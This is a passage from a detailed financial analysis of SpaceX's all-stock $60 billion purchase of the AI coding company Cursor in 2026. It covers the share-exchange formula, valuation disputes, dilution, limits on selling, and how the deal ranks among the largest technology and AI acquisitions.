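Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a theory of takeovers on this effect in *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions* (2003). They assume the stock market misprices companies and managers know it. The managers of an overvalued company then have a reason to buy other businesses with its shares, even if the deal cuts no costs and adds no sales. When the overvaluation ends, each old share has more real assets behind it than it would have had without the purchase.

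The target can be overvalued too, as long as it is less overvalued than the buyer. If Cursor was worth only 32% of its $60 billion price, the same fraction Morningstar estimated for SpaceX, neither side gained from the exchange. This is a real possibility, because the price agreed in April was about twice Cursor's valuation five months earlier. But SpaceX looked much more expensive than Cursor. Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026) put SpaceX's market value at about 141 times its 2025 revenue and nearly 78 times Morningstar's forecast of its 2026 revenue. Cursor's price was about 15 times its annualized revenue, by Lazarus's figures. Revenue multiples are a crude measure of overvaluation, because a company with better prospects deserves a higher one, but a gap this large fits the theory.

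Shleifer and Vishny also argue that targets accept overvalued shares because the people who decide for them have shorter horizons and can cash out before the price falls. Cursor's case was a little different, because it had agreed to the option in April, before SpaceX shares had a market price. By June it could not refuse the shares for being overvalued. The fixed dollar value gave it some protection, but only until completion.

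Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf reach a related conclusion in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). In their model, investors are rational but know less about the company than its managers, and the managers act for existing shareholders who keep their shares. If SpaceX's managers knew that a share was really worth $300, paying for Cursor at $192.46 a share would mean handing over shares worth $94 billion, so they would go ahead only if Cursor was worth at least that much. If they knew that a share was worth $62, a Cursor worth $20 billion would be enough. Including the fees for walking away lowers both thresholds by $10 billion. Managers are thus more willing to pay in shares when the shares are overpriced, so investors who understand this should treat such a payment as a bad sign and mark the shares down.

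On this theory, a company with spare cash or room to borrow should use those first. SpaceX had $100 billion and lenders willing to provide more, yet it paid in shares. That looks like a sign that its managers thought the shares were overpriced, but there are good reasons to discount it:

- SpaceX needed the cash for data centers, so little of it was really spare.
- The April agreement already required payment in shares if the purchase closed after the offering. In June, SpaceX was choosing whether to buy, and the form of payment was settled.
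- SpaceX borrowed $25 billion ten days after the signing, when managers who thought the shares vastly overpriced would rather have sold more of them. This point is weak too, because underwriters usually make a newly listed company promise not to sell more shares for some months.

The share price rose again on 16 June rather than falling on the news. But investors had known about the option since April, and the prospectus gave an example of how many shares SpaceX might issue, so they learned little from the signing. It is unclear what SpaceX's managers believed about the share price. If the shares were overpriced, paying with them would benefit the existing owners whether or not the managers had planned it.

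### Were the shares overpriced?

Morningstar's $62 estimate is an average over several scenarios for SpaceX's future, and Morningstar rated the uncertainty as very high. It thought the market price made sense only if nearly everything went right. SpaceX would have to reuse Starship rockets quickly and build a profitable business from data centers in orbit, and it had not yet done either.

Morningstar did not consider Cursor a bargain, even though SpaceX was paying with such expensive shares. It judged the purchase more or less neutral and lowered its fair value estimate for a SpaceX share from $63 to $62. With 312 million new shares, that change implies that Cursor added about $6 billion to Morningstar's estimate of SpaceX's total value. Because both per-share estimates are rounded to whole dollars, the actual figure could be anywhere from below zero to about $19 billion. In Morningstar's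 best case, the purchase raised the value of a share from $154 to $169, which implies that Cursor added about $250 billion. Morningstar apparently saw a small chance that Cursor would add a huge amount of value, and expected it to add little or even lose value in most other scenarios.

Most analysts valued SpaceX far more highly. The underwriters' analysts could not publish for 25 days after the offering. When they did, in early July, the average price target across Wall Street was $236, according to The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 17 banks from the offering that gave targets, ranging from $190 at Stifel to $800 at Raymond James. All 17 targets were above the shares' closing price of $160 on 6 July.

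Their agreement is less impressive because all 17 had helped sell the shares. Five banks handled about 85% of the offering and stood to collect most of the half-billion-dollar fee, Fortune reports, and they could hope for more work because SpaceX needed so much financing. The 17 also set widely different price targets. *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion* (Cabili, 2026) gives targets of $205 and $300 for the two lead underwriters.

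Firms that did not underwrite the offering were more cautious. SatNews' *MoffettNathanson Initiates Cautious “Neutral” Coverage on Post-IPO SpaceX Valuations* (2026) reports a price target of $131 from MoffettNathanson, which published a study in July. Oppenheimer recommended the shares but set a target of only $190, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX shares surge 6%, company's valuation tops USD 2 trillion* (2026). The shares passed that level the same day.

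| Estimate of what a SpaceX share is worth | $ | Implied value of the shares for Cursor at a market price of $192.46, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, fair value | 62 | 19 |
| MoffettNathanson, target | 131 | 41 |
| Morningstar, best case | 169 | 53 |
| Oppenheimer, target | 190 | 59 |
| Goldman Sachs, target | 205 | 64 |
| Average target in July | 236 | 74 |
| Morgan Stanley, target | 300 | 94 |

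The targets somewhat overstate what the analysts thought the shares were worth in June, because a target is usually a forecast of the price 12 to 18 months ahead and investors expect a return for waiting. If they want 10% a year, Goldman's target of $205 in a year's time is worth about $186 today. So even that target implied that SpaceX was slightly overpriced at $192.46, though not at the $160 of early July.

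Several things could also have pushed the share price above the company's value for a while. *When Unicorns Fly*, Morningstar's first full study of SpaceX, had pointed to the small number of shares on sale, the support of almost every investment bank and the strong demand for anything connected with AI. SpaceX could also join the Nasdaq 100 after only 15 trading days, and funds that copy the index would then have to buy its shares. These reasons don't show that $62 was right, but they do make $192.46, a price from the second day of trading, a poor measure of what SpaceX was worth.

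The optimistic analysts' figures undermine the idea of a free purchase more than Morningstar's do. If Morgan Stanley was right, SpaceX was paying for Cursor with shares that would prove to be worth much more than $60 billion, and SpaceX's existing shareholders should have preferred to pay cash. The purchase was cheap only if the shares were overpriced, and even then it was far from free, since the real cost would be below $5 billion only if a SpaceX share were worth less than about $16.

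The size of any discount also depended on the market price at completion. By 4 August the shares had fallen to $125, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). At that price SpaceX would have to issue 480 million shares, worth about $30 billion on Morningstar's estimate instead of $19 billion.

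## August 2026: how $60 billion became SpaceX shares

Just before the signing in June, $60 billion was worth about 312 million SpaceX shares at the market price. When the purchase closed on 14 August, it was worth about 465 million, including the awards and options that Cursor's employees held. SpaceX's share price had fallen by a third, and the contract required SpaceX to make up for the fall with extra shares.

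### The formula

SpaceX's subsidiary X67 merged into Cursor and ceased to exist. SpaceX's shares in X67 became the only shares in Cursor, and every old Cursor share turned into a right to receive SpaceX shares. Cursor remained the same legal company, so it generally did not have to transfer its contracts one by one to a new company. A merger binds all shareholders once enough of them approve, and Cursor had 48 hours after signing to deliver approval from holders of a majority of the votes. Shareholders who had not agreed could generally ask a Delaware court to set a fair cash value for their shares.

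The merger agreement that SpaceX filed in June sets out the conversion in three steps:

1. Divide $60 billion by the number of Cursor shares, counting every employee stock award and option as a share. The result is the value of one Cursor share.
2. Find the seven-day average price of SpaceX's Class A shares.
3. Divide the value of a Cursor share by that average price. The result is the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares that each Cursor share becomes.

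Each Cursor share becomes ($60 billion ÷ N) ÷ P SpaceX shares, where N is the number of Cursor shares and P is the average SpaceX share price. Multiplying by N gives a total of $60 billion ÷ P SpaceX shares, so that number depended only on SpaceX's share price.

Any awards that Cursor granted before completion therefore came at the expense of its other owners. In April, Cursor had promised employees about 1.8 million shares in stock awards. The August figures imply about 3.2 million, so the fixed $60 billion was divided among more claims.

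The formula has no upper limit on the number of shares. Some contracts include a "collar", which stops adjusting the number once the buyer's share price moves outside a set range, but SpaceX carried the whole risk of a fall in its price. At $60 a share, it would have owed a billion shares. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote when the new shares reach 20% of the existing ones, which would have happened only if the price fell below about $23.

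Under the contract, if SpaceX had still been private when it signed, the share price would have come from its latest quarterly valuation, of the kind private companies obtain for tax purposes when they grant options. Cursor's owners would then have had to rely on a valuation that SpaceX had commissioned.

### How options entered the count

An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so it is worth less than a share. The merger agreement still counts each option as a full share. Unlike many agreements to buy private companies, it does not add the options' total exercise price to the $60 billion.

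The bakery example shows the difference. Suppose Alder has 5.4 million shares, and its employees have options to buy another 600,000 at $2 each. Exercising all the options would cost the employees $1.2 million.

| | Cursor's method | Adding the exercise money |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to divide | $60 million | $61.2 million |
| Value per Alder share (6 million in the count) | $10.00 | $10.20 |
| Value of the 5.4 million shares | $54.0 million | $55.1 million |
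| Value of the options if exercised at once | $4.8 million | $4.9 million |
| Total value to Alder's side | $58.8 million | $60.0 million |

Under Cursor's method, Alder's side receives $1.2 million less than the headline price, exactly the total exercise price of the options. The method therefore favored SpaceX in the Cursor deal. Cursor's options accounted for about $5.7 billion of the $60 billion, before subtracting the exercise price employees must pay.

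SpaceX did not publish the exercise prices. Companies usually set them at the estimated value of a common share on the day of the grant, and before the April agreement investors had valued Cursor at no more than half the purchase price. The exercise money was therefore probably well under $2.9 billion. If exercise prices averaged a tenth of the deal value, Cursor's side received about $59.4 billion.

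Each Cursor option became a SpaceX option with the same vesting schedule, the timetable on which employees earn it. At an exchange ratio of 9.6, for example, an option to buy one Cursor share for $96 would become an option to buy 9.6 SpaceX shares for $10 each, so the employee would still pay $96 in total.

### Antitrust clearance and the date of completion

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify American antitrust authorities of large purchases and then wait, normally for 30 days. SpaceX and Cursor had 20 business days after signing to file. They also needed clearance in some other countries, listed in a schedule that SpaceX left out of its public filing.

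The contract allowed plenty of time for an investigation. Either company could generally walk away if the purchase had not closed within 270 days, but extensions for antitrust reviews could add another 180. SpaceX would have owed Cursor $4 billion if regulators had blocked the purchase, or the $10 billion fee if Cursor had ended the agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it or failed to close when required. The contract split both fees between termination and services in the same proportions as in April.

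The companies needed little of that time. Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* reports that the clearances came on schedule, and the purchase closed 59 days after signing. In-depth American antitrust investigations usually take many months, so the authorities evidently did not open one.

The date of clearance largely determined which share prices counted, because the companies had to close within four business days of the last condition being met. SpaceX therefore could not wait for its shares to recover. The seven trading days before completion ran from 5 to 13 August. The shares had fallen to $125 on 4 August but soon partly recovered, and by 7 August Fortune (2026) had published an explanation of the rise.

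### The average price

Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, gives the share counts from SpaceX's closing report. Cursor's common and preferred shares became 389,289,254 Class A shares, and employees' vested stock awards became another 1,752,426 before tax withholding. SpaceX also replaced unvested stock awards and options equivalent to about 29.1 million and 44.4 million SpaceX shares, respectively.

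The $60 billion covered all four groups, including the employees' awards and options, for a total of about 464.5 million shares. Dividing $60 billion by that total gives a seven-day average price of about $129.16. SpaceX rounded two of the counts to the nearest 100,000, so this price could be off by about three cents either way. Dividing by only 389 million gives $154, which is too high because it leaves out the awards and options.

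| Cursor holding | SpaceX shares, million | Value at $129.16, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389.3 | 50.3 |
| Vested stock awards | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Unvested stock awards | 29.1 | 3.8 |
| Options, before exercise prices | 44.4 | 5.7 |
| Total | 464.5 | 60.0 |

About $50.5 billion of the price went to people who owned Cursor shares or had already earned them. The other $9.5 billion was in awards and options, most of which employees could lose by leaving too early. Employees also had to keep working at the company to keep some of the 389 million shares. In April, Cursor had 2.6 million restricted shares, which employees own but the company can take back if they leave, and these would have become roughly 25 million SpaceX shares.

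### Who paid for the fall in SpaceX's price

The next table applies the formula at several prices. The last column assumes that shares issued at completion make up 84% of the total, as they did in August. The 391 million shares that SpaceX issued are comparable with that column, but not with the 312 million that Fortune and others quoted in June, which included employees' awards and options.

| SpaceX share price | $ | All shares, awards and options, million | Shares issued at completion, million |
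|---|---|---|---|
| Last close before signing, 15 June | 192.46 | 312 | 262 |
| 6 July | 160.00 | 375 | 316 |
| Offer price in June | 135.00 | 444 | 374 |
| Seven-day average, 5 to 13 August | 129.16 | 465 | 391 |
| 4 August | 125.00 | 480 | 404 |

SpaceX's share price fell by 33% between the signing and the seven-day average, so the number of shares needed to cover the $60 billion rose by 49%. SpaceX had to provide 153 million more shares, awards and options than it would have at the June price. These additional shares, awards and options were worth $19.7 billion at the August average.

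If the contract had fixed the number of shares at 312 million, Cursor's owners would have borne that loss, receiving $40.3 billion instead of $60 billion. Under the agreement's other terms, they could have refused to close if something seriously damaged SpaceX's business, but not because of a drop in its share price alone.

SpaceX's existing shareholders bore the cost instead. The extra shares gave Cursor's side about 1.1% more of SpaceX than a fixed number of shares would have. Musk, with about 46% of the company, bore roughly $9 billion of the $19.7 billion. These losses came on top of the fall in value of the shares he and the others already owned.

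The $19.7 billion depends heavily on using the share price from 15 June, the second day of trading. With the $135 offer price instead, fixing the dollar value made SpaceX issue only about 20 million extra shares, worth $2.6 billion. It is also doubtful that Cursor's owners would have accepted a fixed number of shares based on two days of trading, with the price up 43% from the offering, so that number might well have been larger than 312 million.

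If the market was overvaluing SpaceX in June, the fall in its share price also raised the real cost of the purchase, because SpaceX had to issue more shares. At Morningstar's fair value of $62 a share, the whole package was worth $29 billion based on the number of shares at the August average price, up from $19 billion based on the number at the June price. If Morningstar assumed the June number, the additional shares would lower its fair value by about 70 cents a share, which would make its judgment that the deal was roughly neutral a little generous.

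### Dilution

SpaceX had 13.18 billion Class A and Class B shares outstanding on 28 July. Nordqvist divides the 391 million new shares by that figure and gets about 3%. The actual dilution is slightly smaller because the total should also include the new shares.

| New shares counted | Million | As a percentage of the 13.18 billion | As a percentage of the enlarged total | What a 10% holder keeps |
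|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued at completion | 391.0 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 9.71% |
| With unvested stock awards | 420.1 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 9.69% |
| With unvested awards and options | 464.5 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 9.66% |

The last row slightly overstates the effect because it includes Cursor's awards and options but leaves out those of SpaceX's own employees, which totaled about 620 million at the end of March. If those are included, the whole Cursor package comes to about 3.3% of SpaceX on a fully diluted basis. Some Cursor employees will also leave before earning their awards, and those who exercise options will pay SpaceX for the shares.

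In early June, before SpaceX had a market price, Fortune (2026) estimated dilution of about 3.5%. That proved more accurate than the 2.3% implied by the price at signing, because the August average price was close to the offer price.

A later share count supports these figures. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares on 15 October, or 13.58 billion in total. That is about 400 million more than on 28 July, and the Cursor purchase accounts for nearly all of the increase.

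The effect on control was much smaller, because the Class B shares carried more than 53 billion votes. The 391 million new shares had about 0.6% of SpaceX's votes in October.

### What investors and founders received

SpaceX's filing lists Cursor's shares by funding round but not by investor. Each round's shares can still be valued because common and preferred shares converted at the same ratio.

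Cursor had 40.2 million shares outstanding on 18 April. Dividing the 389.3 million SpaceX shares by that number gives 9.68 per Cursor share. The true ratio was probably closer to 9.6, since the number of options had fallen by August and employees had presumably turned some of them into shares. At that ratio, a Cursor share was worth about $1,240 at completion.

| Cursor shares | Number in April, million | SpaceX shares received, million | Value at completion, $ billion |
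|---|---|---|---|
| Seed rounds | 5.25 | 50 | 6.5 |
| Series A | 5.09 | 49 | 6.3 |
| Series B | 1.53 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Series C | 3.85 | 37 | 4.8 |
| Series D | 3.71 | 36 | 4.6 |
| Common shares | 20.81 | 200 | 25.8 |

Investors in the Series D round of November 2025 had paid $2.3 billion, or about $621 a share, and doubled their money in nine months. The seed shares gained far more and were worth $6.5 billion at completion. They presumably include those from the $8 million investment that OpenAI's startup fund led in 2023. If the fund still held its shares, it became a shareholder in SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI.

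If each founder still owned the 4.5% that Entrepreneur estimated in November, each stake would be worth about $2.7 billion, or 21 million SpaceX shares. The amount would be lower if further awards by Cursor reduced the founders' percentages or if they have sold shares since then.

Some of Cursor's staff who owned shares had also signed "revest" agreements before the merger agreement. Such agreements usually require people to stay for a further period to keep shares they already own. SpaceX did not publish the terms or the names, but the agreements very likely covered the founders who still worked there, because much of what SpaceX was buying was the team.

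The sellers also expected to postpone their taxes, because the companies designed the merger to qualify as a tax-free reorganization. In such a reorganization, American owners generally pay no federal income tax on the exchange until they sell the new shares, whereas a cash purchase would normally have made their gains taxable immediately. SpaceX had agreed to carry out a second merger in some circumstances if the first was not enough to qualify.

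### Limits on selling

SpaceX issued the shares under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the exemption for sales that do not involve a public offering. A buyer that pays the owners of a widely held company in shares usually has to register those shares, which means preparing a detailed document for the securities regulator and sometimes waiting weeks for its review. The exemption let SpaceX skip registration and helped it close the purchase quickly.

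However, Cursor's owners received restricted securities, which they could not immediately sell on Nasdaq. Under Rule 144, the usual route for such sales, outside investors in a company that files regular reports must generally hold the shares for six months. For shares issued on 14 August, that period ends in mid-February 2027. SpaceX could allow earlier sales by registering the shares for resale. The merger agreement mentions a "Resale Registration Statement", so the companies had at least considered this.

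To collect their SpaceX shares, the sellers also had to return a letter that set a lock-up period. SpaceX did not have to remove the transfer restrictions until that period ended, even if Rule 144 would already have allowed a sale. SpaceX left the form of the letter out of its public filing, so the filing does not show how long the lock-up lasts.

By contrast, the contract required SpaceX to register the shares behind the employees' replacement awards as soon as practicable after completion. Registration would normally let employees sell those shares without the six-month wait once they had earned them, subject to any lock-up and SpaceX's trading rules.

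Until the limits on selling end, holders of the 391 million new shares lose about $5 billion for each 10% that SpaceX's share price falls below its August average.

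## Where the purchase ranks among technology and AI acquisitions

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is the third-largest completed technology acquisition between companies without a common owner, measured by what the sellers received at completion. It is the fourth-largest by the prices the buyers announced. SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026 was more than four times as large, but Musk controlled both companies. A purchase that the chip designer Marvell agreed to in November 2026 will also be larger if it is completed.

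### The largest deals

Marvell plans to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts for AI data centers. BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell to buy Lumentum in US$115 billion deal in AI data-center bet* (2026) puts the price at $115 billion including debt and $102.54 billion without it. Most large deals have more than one price, so the table lists them separately.

| Buyer and target | Year announced | Announced equity value, $ billion | Announced value counting debt, $ billion | Equity value at completion, $ billion | Payment |
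|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, xAI | 2026 | 250 | not published | 250 | shares |
| Marvell, Lumentum | 2026 | 102.5 | 115 | due in 2028 | shares |
| Microsoft, Activision Blizzard | 2022 | about 75 | 68.7 | 75.4 | cash |
| Dell, EMC | 2015 | 67 | not published | about 58 | cash and tracking shares |
| Broadcom, VMware | 2022 | 61 | 69 | about 84 | cash and shares |
| SpaceX, Cursor | 2026 | 60 | 57 to 58 | 60 | shares |
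| Investor group, Electronic Arts | 2025 | about 53 | 55 | fixed cash price | cash |
| Musk, Twitter | 2022 | 44 | not published | 44 | cash |
| AMD, Xilinx | 2020 | 35 | not published | about 49 | shares |

Activision Blizzard and Electronic Arts publish video games. EMC made data storage systems, VMware makes software that lets one computer do the work of several, and Xilinx designed chips that customers can reprogram. *The 10 Biggest Merger And Acquisition Deals In 2026* (Whiting, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, another security company. That 2026 deal also belongs in the table, near the bottom.

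The largest technology acquisitions are recent. When Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022, Daniel (2022), in *Elon Musk’s $44 billion Twitter takeover is one of the biggest tech*, ranked the deal as the third-largest technology acquisition in history, behind the purchases of Activision and EMC. Twitter fell to fourth a month later, when Broadcom announced its purchase of VMware.

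### Equity value or enterprise value

News reports usually give the price the buyer announced, but some buyers announce an enterprise value and others an equity value. Microsoft's $68.7 billion for Activision is an enterprise value. Shareholders received $95 a share, or about $75 billion, and Microsoft subtracted the several billion dollars by which Activision's cash exceeded its debt. Broadcom's $61 billion for VMware is an equity value, which excludes the $8 billion of net debt Broadcom also took on.

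Comparing $68.7 billion with $61 billion therefore mixes two measures. Activision was about $14 billion larger than VMware by equity value, but VMware was slightly larger by enterprise value.

Cursor ranks below both on either measure. Its cash lowers its enterprise value to between $57 billion and $58 billion, closer to Electronic Arts at $55 billion. EMC also had a few billion dollars more cash than debt, so its enterprise value was below $67 billion but probably still above Cursor's.

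### Announced value or value at completion

The value of a purchase can change a great deal before completion if the buyer pays with a fixed number of shares. Broadcom bought half of VMware's shares for $142.50 each in cash and the other half for 0.252 of a Broadcom share each. That fraction of a Broadcom share was worth about $134 when Broadcom announced the deal and about $247 at completion eighteen months later. VMware's owners received $30.8 billion in cash and shares worth $53.4 billion, or about $84 billion in all.

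AMD's purchase of Xilinx grew in the same way. AMD had promised 1.7234 of its own shares for each Xilinx share, and its share price rose from about $82 to $113 before completion. That raised the deal's value from $35 billion to about $49 billion.

EMC's shareholders fared worse. For each share, they received $24.05 in cash and about a ninth of a tracking share, whose price was meant to follow part of the VMware stake Dell was acquiring from EMC. When Dell announced the deal, it valued the tracking shares at VMware's share price, about $82. They were worth only about $45 when the deal closed in September 2016, so the total payment was about $58 billion instead of $67 billion.

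By value at completion, Cursor moves ahead of EMC to third place among purchases from independent owners, behind VMware and Activision. If SpaceX had fixed the number of shares in June instead of the dollar value, the purchase would have been worth about $40 billion and ranked below Xilinx and Twitter.

Cursor ranks above EMC by only about $2 billion, and only if employees' awards are counted. About $9.5 billion of the $60 billion was in options and in stock awards that employees had not yet earned. Buyers' accounts generally leave out the part of such awards that pays for future work, as Microsoft's $75.4 billion figure for Activision does. Without the $9.5 billion, Cursor's price is about $50.5 billion, which is less than EMC's price and the agreed price for Electronic Arts, and roughly equal to Xilinx's.

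Lumentum's final value is not yet fixed, because its owners will receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each of their own, whatever those are worth in 2028. According to Dina (2026), in *Marvell Lumentum acquisition*, Marvell's shares fell about 5% on the morning of the announcement. That took about $5 billion off the offer. The shares would have to fall about 41% from the price used in the announcement before Lumentum was worth less than Cursor. That would be a large fall, but the companies have well over a year to wait. Shareholders and regulators must also approve the deal. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion in 2020 but gave up in 2022 after regulators objected.

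### Adjusting for inflation

The next table shows equity values in approximate 2026 dollars, adjusted for the rise in American consumer prices since each deal was announced or completed. Those prices have risen by roughly 40% since Dell announced its purchase of EMC in 2015 and by almost a fifth since Microsoft announced its purchase of Activision in January 2022.

| Target | Announced equity value in 2026 dollars, $ billion | Equity value at completion in 2026 dollars, $ billion |
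|---|---|---|
| EMC | 94 | 80 |
| Activision Blizzard | 88 | 81 |
| SDL | 79 | below 40 |
| VMware | 70 | 91 |
| Cursor | 60 | 60 |
| Xilinx | 45 | 57 |

SDL appears only because of the adjustment. It made lasers for fiber-optic networks, and JDS Uniphase agreed to buy it for $41 billion in shares in July 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. JDS Uniphase's share price then collapsed, and by completion in February 2001 the payment was worth much less than half of that. (Lumentum was once part of JDS Uniphase, which split in two in 2015.)

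Adjusting for inflation moves Cursor down one place on both measures. It falls to fifth by announced value, behind SDL, and to fourth by value at completion, behind EMC, whose owners received about $20 billion more than Cursor's in 2026 dollars.

### Size relative to the buyer

Cursor was a small purchase for SpaceX, which issued shares at completion equal to 2.9% of the enlarged company. By comparison, Lumentum's owners will hold about 33% of Marvell, and Xilinx's owners received about 26% of AMD. VMware's owners received about 12% of Broadcom as well as cash, and Dell had to borrow tens of billions of dollars to buy EMC. A mistake costing the same number of dollars would have hurt any of those buyers far more than it would hurt SpaceX.

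### Mergers under one controlling owner

The xAI merger is by far the largest deal in the first table. It valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus calls the merger a transaction "between entities under common control" because Musk controlled both companies.

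In an ordinary purchase, the seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one, so the price they agree on is some evidence of what the company is worth. Musk was on both sides of the xAI merger. Neither company had a market price, and SpaceX paid in shares, so the merger settled only what share of the combined company xAI's owners would get, which was about a fifth. Valuing SpaceX at $500 billion and xAI at $125 billion would have given them the same share, and the deal would have looked half as large.

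Counting the xAI merger also means counting Twitter several times. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion, and xAI acquired it in 2025 at an equity value that Musk put at $33 billion. The $250 billion price for xAI then included Twitter again.

The xAI merger still belongs in a list of deals by size, labeled as a merger of two Musk companies, because both had outside shareholders whose holdings changed. According to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, xAI had raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026. That round reportedly valued xAI at about $230 billion, so outsiders had recently paid a price close to the one Musk used. But the merger is a poor comparison for Cursor's price, which Cursor's investors could have refused.

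### Media and telecom deals

AOL, then the largest American internet provider, agreed in January 2000 to buy the media company Time Warner for shares worth about $165 billion. AOL's share price then fell, so the payment was worth a little over $100 billion when the deal closed a year later. In 2026 dollars, the announced price is more than $300 billion, higher than xAI's.

AOL's merger with Time Warner counts as a technology deal only if deals are classified by the buyer. AOL was a technology company, but it was buying magazines, film studios and cable television. Classifying deals by the target makes more sense in a ranking of what buyers paid for technology, and that excludes the AOL deal. It also excludes purchases of telephone networks and Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

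Published rankings usually leave out Time Warner. Daniel ranks Twitter third, which is possible only if Time Warner is excluded. Dina, citing Bloomberg data, calls Lumentum the largest technology deal ever apart from xAI, which also requires excluding Time Warner.

Some targets are harder to classify. Activision could count as an entertainment company, which would move Cursor up one place. Classifying deals by the buyer would also be difficult. Most people think of SpaceX as a rocket company, but its prospectus gives its main industry code as 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing.

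### Why published lists disagree

Lists also differ in the date they use. Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, in March 2025 and completed the purchase in 2026. Glasner (2025), in *Startup M&amp;A Crests Higher In First Half Of 2025*, counts it in the first half of 2025, when it made up about a third of all spending on startup acquisitions. Whiting counts it among the biggest deals of 2026.

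A deal's rank also depends on which deals a list covers. Whiting writes for companies that sell and install business technology, and the introduction to the December 2026 list names Zscaler, Wiz and many much smaller deals but neither Cursor nor Lumentum. Dina calls Lumentum the largest deal of 2026 by equity value without noting xAI as an exception, although the xAI merger also took place that year. Dina mentions that exception only for the all-time technology record.

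The next table gives Cursor's place under each rule, among the deals discussed here and without media or telecom companies.

| Rule | Place counting xAI | Place without xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced equity value, including Lumentum | 6th | 5th |
| Announced equity value, completed deals only | 5th | 4th |
| Announced enterprise value, completed deals only | 5th | 4th |
| Equity value at completion | 4th | 3rd |
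| Announced equity value in 2026 dollars, completed deals only | 6th | 5th |
| Equity value at completion in 2026 dollars | 5th | 4th |

Adding Time Warner would lower Cursor by one place in every row. Zhitong Finance's *$60 billion deal closed! SpaceX (SPCX.US) completes acquisition of Cursor* (2026) calls the purchase one of the largest in technology history, which is vague but true under all six rules.

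### Venture-backed startups

The purchase has a stronger claim to a record among acquisitions of venture-backed startups. Franco, in *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, calls it the largest such acquisition on record, and SiliconANGLE (2026) calls it the largest startup acquisition ever. Lazarus more cautiously writes that "some say" it may be the largest.

The previous record was Google's $32 billion cash purchase of Wiz. Before that, the best-known large deal was Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. Facebook announced a price of $19 billion in February 2014, including $3 billion of stock awards for employees. By the time the deal closed in October, a rise in Facebook's share price had increased the total to about $22 billion. That is about $31 billion in 2026 dollars, nearly as much as Google paid for Wiz.

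At market prices, which rankings use, Cursor is well ahead of both, even at the $50.5 billion that leaves out options and unearned awards. But Wiz's owners received cash, while Cursor's received shares that most of them could not sell immediately. The full Cursor package was equivalent to about 464.5 million SpaceX shares, so it was worth more than the $32 billion Google paid for Wiz only if a SpaceX share was worth more than about $69. Morningstar estimated in June that a share was worth $62, which would put the Cursor package below Wiz's price.

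xAI is the real obstacle to the record. It had raised money from venture investors in several rounds, and PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly review of American venture capital, discusses its sale to SpaceX alongside Cursor's as a way for those investors to get their money out. If xAI counts as a venture-backed startup, its $250 billion is the record and Cursor is a distant second.

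Crunchbase, a company that tracks startups, evidently leaves xAI out of its count of startup purchases. MEXC's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Tool Cursor For $60B* (2026), a repost of a Crunchbase News article, calls Cursor the biggest purchase of a venture-backed startup so far that year. It totals all such purchases announced by 16 June at $182.7 billion, less than the value of xAI alone. The article does not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that Crunchbase treated the xAI merger as a reorganization of Musk's companies.

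Leaving out the xAI merger is reasonable, because venture investors care about such records as evidence of how much an outside buyer will pay for a startup, and the merger is weak evidence of that. But anyone who leaves it out should say so, and Franco and SiliconANGLE do not.

### AI companies

In this ranking, AI companies are those that train AI models, make specialized chips for them or sell products built mainly on them. This definition excludes Lumentum, whose lasers carry data between machines, and security companies such as Wiz.

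The table also includes licensing-and-hiring deals, which are not quite purchases. In these deals, a large company pays a startup for the right to use its technology and hires its leaders and many of its engineers. The startup continues to exist, often with little left in it. The table marks these deals, and several of their prices come from press reports because the companies did not publish them.

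| Buyer and target | Year | Value, $ billion | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, xAI | 2026 | 250 | merger under one controlling owner |
| SpaceX, Cursor | 2026 | 60 | purchase |
| Nvidia, Groq | 2025 | about 20 | licensing and hiring |
| Microsoft, Nuance | 2021 | 19.7, counting debt | purchase |
| Intel, Mobileye | 2017 | 15.3 | purchase |
| Meta, Scale AI | 2025 | 14.3 | 49% stake and hiring |
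| Nvidia, Hugging Face | 2026 | 12.9 | agreed purchase |
| AMD, World Labs | 2026 | 8.2 | agreed purchase |
| OpenAI, io | 2025 | about 6.5 | purchase |
| Salesforce, Fin | 2026 | about 3.6 | purchase |
| Google, Character.AI | 2024 | about 2.7 | licensing and hiring |
| Google, Windsurf | 2025 | about 2.4 | licensing and hiring |
| Amazon, Adept | 2024 | about 0.3 | licensing and hiring |

Groq designs chips for running AI models, Nuance made speech recognition software, and Mobileye makes driver-assistance systems. Scale AI prepares data for training models, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models. The figures for Hugging Face, World Labs and Fin come from Whiting.

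Cursor's price was about three times that of the next largest deal, whether or not licensing-and-hiring deals count. The gap is smaller when comparing the values of whole companies. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which implied a value of about $29 billion for the whole company, roughly half of Cursor's.

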